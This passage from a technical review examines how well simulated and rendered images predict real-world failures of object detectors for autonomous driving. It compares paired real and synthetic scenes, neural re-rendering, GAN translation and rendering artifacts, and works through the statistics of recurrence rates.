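That hardest scene closely resembles the example of the 100 cars. In both the real and rendered versions, average precision was 0.50 and the detector missed a third of the vehicles. If the misses were unrelated, about 11% of the vehicles would be missed in both versions, or roughly 130 of the 1,226 labelled in the real video. If all the misses recurred, about 400 vehicles would be missed in both. Fokkinga and colleagues did not match vehicles between the versions, so their results fit either number.

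A paired statistical test subtracts the score of each cloned frame from the score of its real partner and checks whether the average difference is zero. For the same scene, an ordinary comparison of the two averages found no significant difference (p = 0.48), while the paired test found one (p = 0.014). However, score differences in opposite directions cancel out in the paired test's average, and neighbouring video frames are so alike that the p-values overstate the certainty of the results.

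Counting shared misses in these videos requires cleaning the labels first. On the forest road, the real video and its clone each had 1,413 labelled vehicles, yet the detector drew 1,022 false boxes in the real video and 267 in the clone. The team inspected the images and found that many real vehicles had no counterpart in the clone. In one frame, the photograph showed at least five cars and the clone showed three. They also found "false" boxes around real cars that nobody had labelled, usually because other cars partly hid them.

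The engine made the opposite mistake by labelling cars that a person can hardly see, so the detector's failure to find them counted as a miss. This explains some of the 1,681 misses in the clone of the crowded urban scene, compared with 345 in the real video. Without a list of vehicles that are visible in both versions, an engineer would record many of these as simulated failures that do not recur. The cloned camera also seemed to point slightly higher than the real one, and a tiny camera movement can change a detector's result.

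### Comparing detections rock by rock

*Instance Performance Difference* (Chen and Negrut, 2024) makes the object-by-object comparison that is missing for KITTI, using rocks as the objects. Chen and Negrut ran YOLOv5 on a NASA set of photographs of an artificial lunar landscape and on rendered copies of the scenes. The images did not line up exactly, and the renderings showed some rocks that a wall's shadow hides in the photographs, so they used an algorithm to match the rocks. It repeatedly picked three labelled rocks from each image, calculated the shift, rotation and stretch that would lay one trio over the other, and kept the transformation that best aligned all the rocks.

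For each rock, they took the best IoU that any predicted box achieved in the photograph and in the rendering. Their measure is the average difference over all $n$ rocks:

$$\text{IPD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\text{IoU}^{real}_i - \text{IoU}^{rendered}_i\right|$$

They rendered the landscape with two models of how a surface reflects light, the general-purpose "Principled" model and the Hapke model, which comes from the study of planetary surfaces. For a detector trained on the real photographs, the difference was 0.23 with the Principled model and 0.32 with the Hapke model. They conclude that the Principled model is closer to reality.

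Neither number is small. If the detector gives every rock it finds an IoU of 0.8 and every rock it misses an IoU of 0, a difference of 0.23 means it found 28% of the rocks in only one of the two images. In the example of the 100 cars, unrelated misses would give a difference of 0.26. The comparison is rough because Chen and Negrut do not report how many rocks the detector missed. They also do not report the difference between two sets of real photographs, which Elmquist and colleagues used as a baseline to estimate how much variation to expect without a simulator.

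The same experiment shows that comparing one renderer with another can miss a large gap between rendered and real images. The results of a detector trained on Principled renderings differed by only 0.05 between the two types of rendering, but by 0.38 between renderings and photographs. For a detector trained on Hapke renderings, the differences were 0.03 and 0.46.

### Images generated from labels

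A team can also leave the game engine's pictures out altogether. Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing*, proposed to take only the labels from the simulator and let a neural network paint the image. Their method has two stages:

1. Take a real photograph and its mask, which gives the class of every pixel (road, car, person and so on). Feed the mask to vid2vid, a network that turns sequences of masks into realistic video. The generated image has the same layout as the photograph but different details. Run the tested model on both and compare.
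2. If the results agree well enough, take masks from a simulator, including scenes that nobody has photographed, turn them into images with the same network, and test the model on those.

The gap between simulation and reality then becomes the gap between photographs and vid2vid images. The first stage measures this gap on pairs with identical labels.

The tested model did semantic segmentation, assigning a class to every pixel rather than drawing boxes. It was trained on Cityscapes, a set of labelled street photographs. The researchers built pairs from 500 labelled Cityscapes images and, because vid2vid needs continuous video, from 15,000 further images labelled by other networks. These images also show ordinary street scenes.

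One of the three measures of transferability is the correlation between the model's score on each photograph and its score on the generated partner. The score is the IoU of predicted and true pixel areas, averaged over classes. The correlation was 0.40 on the small set and 0.46 on the large one, so the score on the generated image accounts for only 16% to 21% of the variation in scores between photographs. For cars alone and for pedestrians alone, the correlation was about 0.7, which accounts for roughly half.

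Another measure compares the kinds of mistake. For each true class $c$ and wrong class $k$, it is the average share of the class's pixels that the model mislabels in that way:

$$\text{FNS}_{c,k} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{pixels of class } c \text{ labelled } k \text{ in image } i}{\text{pixels of class } c \text{ in image } i}$$

It might show, for example, that the model takes 10% of the pavement for road. On the large set, the mistakes were fairly similar for big areas such as road, pavement and buildings but differed for other classes, and the researchers conclude that errors do not always transfer. Because the measure averages over images, it would show perfect agreement even if the model confused pavement and road in one half of the photographs and, among the generated images, only in those paired with the other half.

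For the last measure, Rosenzweig and colleagues trained a program to predict from the model's output alone whether the input was real or generated. The program used 35 measurements of each region the model had marked, such as its size and the model's uncertainty along its edges. If the program could not distinguish the two kinds of input, the model would be behaving the same way on both. It distinguished them easily, and on average even more easily when given only regions that the model had got completely wrong. The failures on generated images therefore differed from those on photographs, even where the scores were similar. Some of these differences may be harmless, and Rosenzweig and colleagues note that practical testing may not require closing the gap completely.

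Errors in the large set's labels can make a model score differently on a photograph and its generated counterpart, even when the model is right about both. If the labelling network mistook a strip of pavement for road, vid2vid generated a road there. A model that correctly identified pavement in the photograph would lose points, but it would gain points for identifying road in the generated image.

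For the second stage, the team passed masks from 100 random CARLA videos through vid2vid. The model's score was 0.196, about 0.07 lower than on the generated copies of the 500 photographs. The score varied between videos, which may point to kinds of scene that the model handles badly. The team left the search for such scenes to future work, so they did not check whether failures found this way recur on real camera images. The generator also adds artifacts. One published image contains a shape that looks almost like a stop sign, and an object detector might well report it as one.

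### Same output, different evidence

A model may give the same output for a real image and its synthetic counterpart, but for different reasons. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to check for this, using scenes from KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2. Ten image generators produced synthetic counterparts of the real frames. The tested models were a steering network and the two parts of the driving model YOLOP that mark the drivable area and the lane lines. None of them draws boxes around objects.

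For each image, the method searches for the smallest change to the pixels that shifts the model's output by a set amount. The changed pixels form a map of the evidence that the output depends on. The researchers then calculate the average squared difference between the maps for the real and synthetic images. They also sort the maps by type of object, which can show, for instance, that a steering network relies on the lane markings in the photograph but on the sky in the synthetic image.

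For all three models, similarity in output or appearance had at most a weak and inconsistent correlation with similarity in the evidence the models used. Because maps of this evidence can be noisy, the team also tested their method on a case with a known, planted difference in evidence. The method found the difference, but comparing the outputs did not.

The maps depend on how the search is set up, and the team limits its claims to these generators, models and scenes. For object detection, the result is mainly another reason not to treat a failure's recurrence on real images as proof of a shared cause.

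### Re-rendering recorded drives

Neural re-rendering produces many pairs without anyone building a 3D model by hand. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a network that learns the colour and density of each point in space from a recorded drive. To produce an image, it adds up the colours along a line from the camera through each pixel. Researchers can hold back some of the recorded frames during training, render the same views, and compare the results with the photographs.

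*Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (Lindström, Hess and colleagues, 2024) paired real images from 111 scenes in nuScenes, a dataset of recorded drives, with images rendered by a NeRF method called NeuRAD. It tested three detectors that use only camera images to place 3D boxes around objects. All three were trained on real nuScenes images.

To check whether a detector made the same mistakes on both kinds of image, the researchers measured detection agreement. They treated the boxes from the real images as if they were the truth and scored the boxes from the rendered images against them, then swapped the roles and averaged the two scores:

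$$\text{DA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{NDS}(D_{rendered} \mid D_{real}) + \text{NDS}(D_{real} \mid D_{rendered})\right]$$

NDS is the standard nuScenes score. Half of it is mean average precision, and the other half measures errors in position, size, heading, speed and other attributes. Two boxes could match here if they were within 2 metres.

The researchers also fine-tuned the detectors, meaning they trained them further, to make them less sensitive to the flaws of rendered images. In one version, they replaced some training photographs with NeRF renderings. In another, they used a second network to add NeRF-like flaws to ordinary photographs, which takes much less computation.

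| Detector | Mean average precision, real | Mean average precision, rendered | Agreement, real training images only | Agreement after NeRF images | Agreement after photographs with added flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 46.3 | 58.7 | 57.3 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 55.4 | 70.7 | 67.9 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 76.6 | 78.9 | 80.7 |

Before this extra training, FCOS3D lost more than half of its precision on rendered images. In badly rendered scenes, even BEVFormer missed cars close to the camera. These failures are false alarms for anyone using the renderings to look for faults. The size of the problem varied widely among the three detectors, although all were tested on the same images, so a recurrence rate measured with one detector may not hold for another.

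Fine-tuning raised the agreement for every detector, but it lowered PETR's precision on real images from 38.6 to 35.1 with NeRF images and to 31.4 with the added flaws. Fine-tuning also produces a new detector, so a company that ships the original cannot rely on tests of the fine-tuned version.

Detection agreement gives limited information about whether failures recur. An object that the detector misses in both images leaves no box in either, so shared misses do not directly affect the score. In the 100-car example, the detector draws 80 correct boxes in each set of images. If the misses are unrelated, 64 of those 80 boxes have a match in the other set, so agreement is 80% even though misses in the rendered images do not help predict misses in the real ones. A false box that appears in both images does raise the score. The 76.6 for BEVFormer also includes penalties for small differences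 in size or speed, so it cannot be converted into a recurrence rate.

The 111 scenes were not chosen because detectors had failed on them. The researchers left out night scenes and heavy rain because no neural renderer for driving could then handle lens flare and water spray. Detectors often fail in these conditions, and an engineer would particularly want to check them.

A search for failures also has to move the car or other road users from their recorded positions, and no real images exist to pair with the resulting renderings. Lindström and colleagues shifted the virtual camera sideways and adjusted the detections from the real images to the new position. With a 2-metre shift, agreement fell from 77.4 to 59.5 for the fine-tuned BEVFormer and from 61.6 to 39.7 for FCOS3D. Part of the drop may be correct behaviour, since a car visible from the old position may be hidden from the new one,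 but this can't be checked without a real image from the new position.

A large difference between the renderings and the photographs on LPIPS or FID is a possible warning sign. Both measures compare features that a neural network extracts from the images. Agreement was lower in scenes where these differences were larger. For BEVFormer without special training, the correlations were −0.66 for LPIPS and −0.67 for FID. FID can also be calculated for shifted views, because it compares whole sets of images rather than pairs, so an engineer could use it to discard the renderings most likely to cause false alarms.

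### Newer neural simulators

Later work has mostly made neural rendering faster, which matters for a search that needs thousands of images. *SaLF* (Chen, Haines and colleagues, 2025) represents a scene as a grid of small cubes, each with a simple formula for colour and density. Its basic version renders about 55 camera images per second and reconstructs a scene in about 20 minutes, compared with 1.3 images per second and 100 minutes for UniSim, an earlier neural simulator.

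One paper compared detections on real and simulated versions of 187 highway sequences. It measured agreement as the average precision of the simulated detections, treating the real detections as ground truth and counting a match when IoU exceeded 0.5. Agreement was 0.78 for SaLF and 0.74 for UniSim. These figures are not comparable with those of Lindström and colleagues, who used a different score and different roads. The paper does not state whether the detector used camera images, lidar or both, so the result may not apply to cameras.

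On a public data set, SaLF's camera images scored worse than UniSim's on LPIPS, and its simulated lidar was less accurate. On highway recordings, however, detections on SaLF's simulated data agreed better with detections on the real data. The two tests used different recordings, but the results suggest that image quality alone is not enough to choose a simulator.

*DecoupleGS* (2026) uses Gaussian splatting, which builds a scene from many soft, coloured blobs that a graphics card can draw quickly. The paper tests UniAD, a model that plans a path directly from camera images, on real images and on renderings of the same driving scenes. The average error of UniAD's path was 0.76 metres on real images, 0.82 metres with DecoupleGS and 0.94 to 1.15 metres with three other simulators. The smallest time to collision was 3.5 seconds on real images, 3.3 seconds with DecoupleGS and 2.4 to 2.9 seconds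 with the others.

These are also averages, and they describe the planned path, which may stay the same even if UniAD misses a parked van in the rendered images but detects it in the real ones.

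## Texture and lighting differences in GTA V and CARLA

Copying scenes one by one takes a lot of work, so most researchers who use GTA V or CARLA compare average scores on separate sets of real and rendered images. How to interpret the comparison depends on which images the detector was trained and tested on.

| Training images | Test images | What the score measures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
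| Real | Real | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | A KITTI-trained detector on KITTI: 92% |
| Real | Rendered | Accuracy of the same detector in simulation | The KITTI-trained detector on synthetic images: 73% |
| Rendered | Real | Whether rendered images can replace photographs in training | A detector trained on GTA V, tested on KITTI |
| Rendered | Rendered | How well the detector has learned the renderer's images | The 2019 Scenic experiments with SqueezeDet |

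A search for detector failures in simulation belongs in the second row and needs the first row for comparison. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, call this use of synthetic images a "probe". Most published figures for the gap between simulation and reality belong in the third row. Fokkinga and colleagues, the TNO team behind the Eindhoven test, found far more research on training with simulated images than on testing with them.

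The two gaps are different quantities. Let $e(m, Y)$ be the score of detector $m$ on test set $Y$, $m_R$ a detector that learned from real images, $m_S$ one that learned from simulated images, and $R$ and $S$ the real and simulated test sets. Then

$$\text{training gap} = e(m_S, S) - e(m_S, R), \qquad \text{testing gap} = e(m_R, R) - e(m_R, S)$$

How a detector trained on photographs performs on simulated images cannot be inferred from how one trained on simulated images performs on photographs, or vice versa. In the laboratory tests with red and green cones, for example, the detector trained on photographs behaved almost identically on real and simulated cones, but the one trained on simulated images did not.

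The percentages in the table, from State's (2018) NVIDIA slides *Bridging the Reality Gap*, give a testing gap of 19 points. State also reported a drop of 15.5 points with no renderer involved: a detector trained on NVIDIA's own photographs scored 89.5% on those and 74.0% on KITTI. He used two different networks, so the drops are only roughly comparable, but a change of city, camera and labelling rules can evidently lower a detector's score almost as much as a change from photographs to renderings. Part of the 19 points is therefore probably a content gap.

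### Training on GTA V

The best-known figures for GTA V come from *Driving in the Matrix* (Johnson-Roberson, Barto et al., 2016). They trained Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes image regions and then classifies them, on screenshots from the game and tested it on all 7,481 labelled KITTI images. They scored only car detections, at an IoU threshold of 0.7. "Easy" cars are fully visible and at least 40 pixels high, while the others can be partly hidden and as little as 25 pixels high.

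| Training images | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from GTA V | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 50,000 from GTA V | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 200,000 from GTA V | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 2,975 real images from Cityscapes | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

Johnson-Roberson and colleagues found that game images beat photographs only in large numbers, though people often cite their study without that condition. A detector trained on 10,000 game images did worse than one trained on 2,975 real ones. The researchers suggest that light, colour and texture vary less in the game, so the detector learns less from each image. The comparison also put Cityscapes at a disadvantage, because the team derived the Cityscapes training boxes from coarse outlines of the cars, and a detector that learns from loose boxes will lose points at an IoU threshold of 0.7.

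Johnson-Roberson is also an author of a later study with a fairer comparison. Carlson, Skinner and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data*, trained Faster R-CNN on 2,975 images from each of four sets, and tested it on 1,480 KITTI images at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

| Training set | Average precision for cars on KITTI |
|---|---|
| KITTI | 79.1 |
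| Cityscapes | 62.7 |
| Virtual KITTI | 54.6 |
| GTA V | 46.8 |

The score fell 16 points in the move from KITTI to photographs of other German streets, and another 16 in the move from those photographs to the game. With 21,000 game images it rose only to 49.8. Virtual KITTI did better than GTA V, although its images look less realistic. Carlson and colleagues attribute this to Virtual KITTI's layout, which copies KITTI's streets. If they are right, a more photorealistic engine does not necessarily produce a smaller gap, because the arrangement of roads and cars also matters.

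Neither study ran a detector trained on photographs on the game images, so they give no testing gap for GTA V.

### Detectors and CARLA images

Three studies trained detectors on CARLA images and tested them on real ones. *Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* (2026), which deals with traffic cameras, tested the newest detector, YOLO26m, on 500 real images containing 7,579 objects. After its original training on COCO photographs, the detector's boxes had an average IoU of 0.80 with the objects they matched. The average fell to 0.54 after training on 4,748 CARLA images and rose to 0.89 after further training on 500 real images. Average IoU measures how well the matched boxes fit, so it is of little use for judging how many objects the detector missed. An average of 0.54 is only just above the usual threshold of 0.5, so many boxes must have fallen below it.

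*YOLO-APD* (2025) gives separate results for people and cars. Its researchers trained a variant of YOLOv8 only on CARLA and then compared its scores on CARLA and KITTI. They used average precision and the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ at a single confidence threshold:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

| Class | Change in average precision, CARLA to KITTI | Change in F1, CARLA to KITTI |
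|---|---|---|
| Person | −0.016 | −0.173 |
| Car | +0.042 | +0.029 |

The detector did slightly better on real cars than on simulated ones. For people, average precision hardly changed but F1 fell sharply. The researchers attribute this to the difference between the two kinds of image and the small number of pedestrians in KITTI. A shift in confidence could also produce the same pattern. For example, if a detector gives simulated pedestrians a confidence of 0.6 and real ones 0.4, and still ranks both above every false box, average precision stays the same because it is calculated over all thresholds. But at a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses every real pedestrian. A falsification tool also judges each image at a fixed threshold, so a small gap in average precision does not rule out a large gap in the failures the tool reports.

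In *AADS* (2019), detectors trained on 1,600 images from CARLA or from Virtual KITTI scored lower on Cityscapes than one trained on 1,600 real images from another data set, ApolloScape. The researchers built a simulator that places rendered vehicles in street photographs, and they conclude that its images may be closer to real ones than fully virtual images are.

*Improve bounding box in Carla Simulator* (2025) found that detection accuracy in CARLA fell as objects got further from the camera, and that training on images 1,280 pixels wide instead of 640 helped most with distant objects. The KITTI results above suggest that detectors have the same weakness on real images, but the CARLA study used only simulated images, so it doesn't show whether accuracy falls as steeply in photographs.

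The figures for light and weather come from *CARLA Scenarios*, a data sheet in the repository of the German research organisation Fraunhofer. It lists scores for simulated crashes at a roundabout. The detectors were apparently trained on two collections of real photographs, BDD and COCO, so this is one of the few sources for the second row of the four-way table. The difficulty ratings also come from the data sheet, and the scores are mean average precision in per cent for the standard version of each detector.

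| Condition in CARLA | Difficulty | BDD | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly dark | 2 | 77.4 | 73.5 |
| Night | 5 | 58.7 | 52.0 |
| Dark night | 6 | 61.4 | 53.3 |
| Very dark night | 7 | 49.2 | 40.7 |
| Light fog | 2 | 74.0 | 69.7 |
| Thicker fog | 4 | 48.2 | 33.5 |
| Fog and darkness | 5 | 44.8 | 44.7 |

The scores fell by 26 and 36 points from the lighter to the thicker fog, and by 28 and 33 from the slightly dark scene to the very dark night. These drops don't establish that the detectors need more training images of fog and darkness, because the table has no matching results from real images. Simulated darkness in Eindhoven and simulated fog in Ingolstadt also predicted the real results poorly. CARLA is a different program, but its night and fog have to be checked against photographs before these scores are used to make decisions.

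### Changing one camera effect at a time

A rendered image differs from a photograph in many ways at once. To separate them, Carlson and colleagues imitated five things that a camera does to an image:

- Chromatic aberration: a lens bends colours by different amounts, which leaves coloured fringes along edges. The program enlarges the green part of the image slightly and shifts the colours against one another.
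- Blur: the program smooths the image as if it were out of focus.
- Exposure: it brightens or darkens the image along a curve that flattens out near black and white.
- Noise: it adds random errors to each pixel, with a part that depends on the pixel's brightness.
- Colour shift: it moves all the colours in one direction, as a camera's automatic colour correction might.

Exposure shows how such an effect can destroy information. The formula for the brightness $I$ of a pixel that receives an amount of light $S$ is

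$$I = \frac{255}{1 + e^{-A \cdot S}}$$

where $A$ sets the contrast. To re-expose an image, the program works out $S$ for each pixel, adds a constant and converts the result back. With $A = 1$, a white car with a brightness of 240 in front of a wall with a brightness of 200 differs from it by 40. Adding 1 to $S$ turns these values into 249 and 232, and the difference shrinks to about 18. A detector may then lose the edge of the car. Game engines produce clean images by default, in which this happens less often.

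Carlson and colleagues added one effect at a time to the training images, trained Faster R-CNN on the original and altered images together, and measured the change in average precision on KITTI:

| Effect added to training images | Virtual KITTI | GTA V | Cityscapes (real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromatic aberration | +6.48 | +2.09 | +0.56 |
| Blur | +5.12 | +2.34 | −0.59 |
| Exposure | +2.77 | +1.12 | −0.41 |
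| Noise | +4.00 | +1.26 | +0.12 |
| Colour shift | +3.99 | +1.78 | +1.45 |
| All five | +7.28 | +4.41 | +2.24 |

Chromatic aberration mattered most for Virtual KITTI and blur for GTA V. Exposure mattered least for both. The table doesn't break the appearance gap down into separate parts, because the gains from the individual effects on Virtual KITTI add up to 22 points, while all five effects together gained only 7. The effects must largely do the same job, perhaps by stopping the detector from relying on details that are unnaturally sharp in rendered images.

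Some of each gain may also come from longer training. The altered images doubled the training set, and every network trained for ten passes through its set, so the networks with altered images processed twice as many images. Longer training cannot be the whole explanation, because random rotation, scaling and cropping of the full Virtual KITTI set lowered precision by 3 points. *Sensor Transfer* (2018), a follow-up, replaces the randomly chosen effects with ones that a network learns from a real data set, so that the altered images resemble those of a particular camera.

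All these numbers measure which effects, when used in training, help a detector trained on renderings work on photographs. The much smaller gains for Cityscapes suggest that detectors trained on real images already handle most of these effects. To find out which effects matter in a failure search, a team could apply each one to the rendered images on which a detector trained on real images fails, then count how many failures disappear without retraining the detector. This experiment would take very little work, since the images and the code already exist.

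Filters on a finished image cannot change its shadows, its indirect light or the material of its surfaces. Chen and Negrut came closest to testing materials on a fixed detector. In their lunar landscape, changing only the formula for reflected light altered the gap between photographs and renderings. To test shadows and indirect light, a team would have to render each failing scene several times with one setting changed. Generative models may be an alternative. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe editing tools that change the weather or the look of an object in an existing image while preserving the layout, so a team could start from a photograph that the detector handles well and alter one thing, though the tool may add artifacts.

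### Translating game images into photographs

A network can learn to make rendered frames look like photographs without modelling the camera. Richter, Abu AlHaija and Koltun (2021), in *Enhancing photorealism enhancement*, trained one to make GTA V frames look like Cityscapes images. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network alters images, another, the discriminator, tries to tell the altered images from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other.

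Earlier GANs often added trees to the sky of GTA V frames and star-shaped logos along the bottom edge. Richter and colleagues traced this to differences in content between GTA V and Cityscapes. GTA V frames usually show sky at the top, while Cityscapes photographs often show trees there and the recording car's bonnet, with its star, at the bottom. The discriminator can therefore recognise a photograph by the leaves at the top, so the generator learns to add leaves there.

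To counter this, they gave the discriminator only small patches, about 7% of an image, and compared each patch from the game with a real patch of similar content. They also gave the network that alters the images extra data from the game engine for every pixel, such as its depth, the direction its surface faces, its material and the light falling on it.

Richter and colleagues measured the result by comparing features that a neural network extracts from the images. On the Kernel Inception Distance, a common measure, their method lowered the distance between GTA V and Cityscapes from 41.4 to 11.0, while adjusting the game's colours to match the photographs left it at 41.3. They argue that this measure mostly reflects what the images show, so they also compared patches with the same content. On one measure of these patches, colour adjustment alone lowered the distance from 917 to 210, and their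 method lowered it to 15. By that measure, much of the difference in appearance between GTA V and Cityscapes is colour. In 50,000 comparisons, people also found the new images more realistic than those from ten other methods.

None of this involved a detector. Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022), in *Evaluating a GAN for enhancing camera simulation for robotics*, examined whether the same method makes simulated tests more predictive. They used the translated GTA V images with networks that assign a class to each pixel. They also trained a version of the GAN for their cone laboratory, where they tested YOLOv5. They compared the networks' accuracy on real and rendered patches with similar true labels, much as in their other cone study.

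| Network | Trained on | Effect of translation on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel labelling, ready-made version | Real images, including Mapillary Vistas, a second set of street photographs | Gap grew |
| Pixel labelling, retrained version | Cityscapes only | Gap shrank by 20–30% |
| Pixel labelling | GTA V, plain or translated | Gap about three times smaller with translated images |
| Cone detector | Real images | Mixed; one version of the GAN made green cones worse |
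| Cone detector | Simulated images, plain or translated | Gap shrank |

Translation clearly helped with training but was unreliable for testing. The ready-made network was trained on a wider range of photographs, and Elmquist and colleagues suspect that it could already handle the game's appearance, so translation had little to improve. A company's detector will probably resemble that network more than the one trained only on Cityscapes, so the ready-made network's results, the least encouraging in the table, are the most relevant to a failure search.

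The training results may also look better than they are, because a network that scores lower in simulation has less room to drop on real images. On test images like those it had learned from, the network trained on translated images reached an average IoU of 69.9%, compared with 75.1% for the one trained on plain game images.

The retrained network mislabelled large areas of road in untranslated GTA V images, probably because the game's road surface looks unlike a German one. Translating the images removed much of this error. An engineer investigating those failures in the game would have been studying a problem with the game's road texture.

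But a translator can also remove failures that matter. Richter's method adds greenery to the dry hills of GTA V to match the German climate, and makes the asphalt smoother. If a detector misses a sand-coloured car in front of a sand-coloured hill, it may find the car once the hill is green. The failure would disappear from the test, although a driver in California or Spain could meet the same scene. A translator can create false failures too. If it adds an object, the engine's labels do not include it, so detecting it counts as a false positive. Elmquist and colleagues therefore require that a GAN leave the true labels unchanged, add no artifacts, and keep its output consistent from one frame to the next.

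Recent work has made translation easier to use. *CARLA2Real* (Pasios and Nikolaidis, 2024) applies Richter's method to CARLA. *REGEN* (2025) presents a faster method that translates GTA V frames in real time, and compares it with Richter's and with CUT, a lighter translator. Speed matters when searching thousands of scenes and in closed-loop tests, where the translator has to keep up with the car. Elmquist and colleagues found that a more realistic image did not always make a test more predictive, so a team should check any new translator with its own detector. Small average differences can also hide large ones in single sequences, as in the model-car tests.

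### How much depends on the detector

How realistic a simulator appears to be can depend on the detector used to test it. *Investigating the Sim-to-Real Generalizability of Deep Learning Object Detection Models* (2024), from the German Aerospace Center, measured how much the training gap varies between detectors. The researchers trained 12 models on images of aerial refuelling from the Unreal Engine, which CARLA also uses, and tested them on 4,969 real images. They chose aircraft because the scenes are simple, with few reflections and no complicated ground. Each model was trained 12 times with different settings, and 115 of the 144 runs produced a usable detector.

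A detector consists of a feature extractor, which turns the pixels into a compact description of the image, and an architecture around it, which turns that description into boxes. With the same extractor and four different architectures, the gap ranged from 6.6 to 10.1 points. With the same architecture and nine different extractors, it ranged from 0.7 to 18.0. Three of the nine, all inside Faster R-CNN, illustrate the range (the values for VGG-16 follow from the published differences):

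| Feature extractor | Score on simulated images | Score on real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90.7 | 80.9 | 9.8 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 77.9 | 77.2 | 0.7 |
| VGG-16 | About 88.5 | About 70.5 | 18.0 |

VGG-16 beats MobileNet by more than ten points on simulated images but trails it by almost seven on real ones, so a team choosing between them in the simulator would have picked the less accurate one for real images. MobileNet had the smallest gap between simulated and real results, but ResNet-50 was the most accurate on real images despite a much larger gap.

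The training algorithm also mattered. The largest gap among the best models was 18.0 points with Adam and 11.9 with the older stochastic gradient descent. The paper recommends testing several models before drawing conclusions about a simulator.

These are training gaps for one kind of scene, and the 12 models include no transformers, which many newer detectors use. The best comparison of testing gaps is still the one by Lindström and colleagues, in which three detectors lost very different amounts of precision on the same neural renderings. Newer models still have the problem. YOLO26m did worse on real traffic after training on CARLA alone, and Hofmeijer and colleagues report that even large models trained on very broad image collections lose accuracy on unfamiliar material, especially in specialised fields. A gap that one team measured with one detector is therefore a poor guide to another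 team's detector, even in the same simulator.

### From an average gap to single failures

Average scores put limits on the recurrence rate. Suppose that 100 cars appear in both photographs and renderings, and a detector misses 10 in the photographs and 30 in the renderings. At most 10 of the 30 simulated failures can recur, so the recurrence rate is at most 33%. At least 20 are false alarms, but the average scores don't show which ones.

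If a translator makes the renderings more realistic and the detector then misses only 10 cars in them, the average gap is zero. As with the paired images, equal totals do not determine the recurrence rate, and closing the gap has removed the only limit the averages placed on that rate. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out more generally that reducing a discrepancy between simulation and reality does not establish that simulated and physical tests give the same verdict.

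If the game is easier than reality, the average miss rates set a minimum on how often success in the game is misleading. If the detector misses 10 of 100 cars in the renderings and 30 of the same cars in the photographs, at least 20 of the 90 cars it found in simulation must be among those it missed in the photographs, a rate of at least 22%. Searching more scenes in that simulator would still miss most of the detector's real failures.

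These limits are exact only when both sets show the same cars. In the GTA V and CARLA studies, the two sets show different streets and traffic and sometimes follow different labelling rules, so even a 20-point gap does not set a firm upper limit on the recurrence rate. An engineer can still use the gap to judge how far to trust a simulated score as an estimate of the real one, for that detector and that kind of scene.

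## Failures that exist only in the renderer

A detector can miss a car in a rendered image because the car is hard to see, or because of a rendering artifact, meaning the renderer drew the car in a way that no camera would record. The same feature can be an artifact for one detector and harmless for another. Grass that looks like plastic doesn't matter if the detector still finds the car on it.

### Examples of artifacts

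*VoLo* (Chen, Hadfield and colleagues, 2026) gave a robot arm several vision models trained almost entirely on real images and tested them in different simulators. One was GroundingDINO, an open-vocabulary detector, which looks for whatever object the user names. On images from MuJoCo, a physics simulator whose pictures are not photorealistic, it often returned no box or a mislabelled box for a mug, a plate or a basket. SAM2 and SAM3, which outline objects, outlined nothing or the wrong object. Molmo2, which points at a named object, pointed at the centre of the image. The models worked on images from NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, which the team rendered by path tracing, a method that simulates light bouncing between surfaces.

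The team attributes the failures to the renderer because the same ones appeared in three sets of test scenes, all rendered in MuJoCo. However, they give examples without counts, and the MuJoCo and Isaac Sim images showed different scenes with different 3D models. A crude 3D model of a mug might confuse a detector in any renderer. Most of the team also works for NVIDIA, which makes Isaac Sim. Rendering the same mug on the same table in both programs would show how much of the problem comes from the renderer.

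Artifacts can also come from timing. A game engine alternates between updating the physics and drawing the picture. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) describe how an image can lag behind the physics when the engine draws between two updates, and warn that this could affect tests of perception. Suppose a car 4 metres long crosses the view at 15 metres per second, and the image is a tenth of a second older than the positions from which the engine computes the true box. The car has moved 1.5 metres, so a detector that draws a perfect box around the visible car gets an IoU of 0.45, which counts as a failure at a threshold of 0.5.

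### Why a search favours artifacts

Give each scene a loss, a number that rises as the detector does worse. The loss in simulation is then the sum of two parts:

$$L_{sim} = L_{real} + E$$

Here $L_{real}$ is the loss on a real photograph of the same scene, and $E$ is the rendering error, the amount by which rendering raises or lowers that loss. A search keeps the scenes with the highest $L_{sim}$, whether $L_{real}$ or $E$ makes it high.

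As an illustration, assume that $L_{real}$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero. If a scene has a simulated loss of $s$, its expected real loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{real} \mid L_{sim} = s] = \frac{\sigma_{real}^2}{\sigma_{real}^2 + \sigma_E^2}\, s$$

where the two $\sigma^2$ are the variances. If both are 1, a scene with a simulated loss of 3 has an expected real loss of 1.5. The other 1.5 is rendering error. A longer search raises both parts. The worst of 100 random scenes has a simulated loss of about 3.5 and an expected real loss of 1.8, and the worst of 10,000 has about 5.4 and 2.7.

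If any loss above 2 counts as a failure, 7.9% of scenes in this illustration fail in simulation and 2.3% fail in reality. About 18% of the scenes that fail in simulation also fail in reality (the recurrence rate), compared with 0.9% of those that pass in simulation. The search is useful because scenes that fail in simulation are about 20 times as likely to fail in reality as scenes that pass, but about four out of five of the failures it finds are false alarms.

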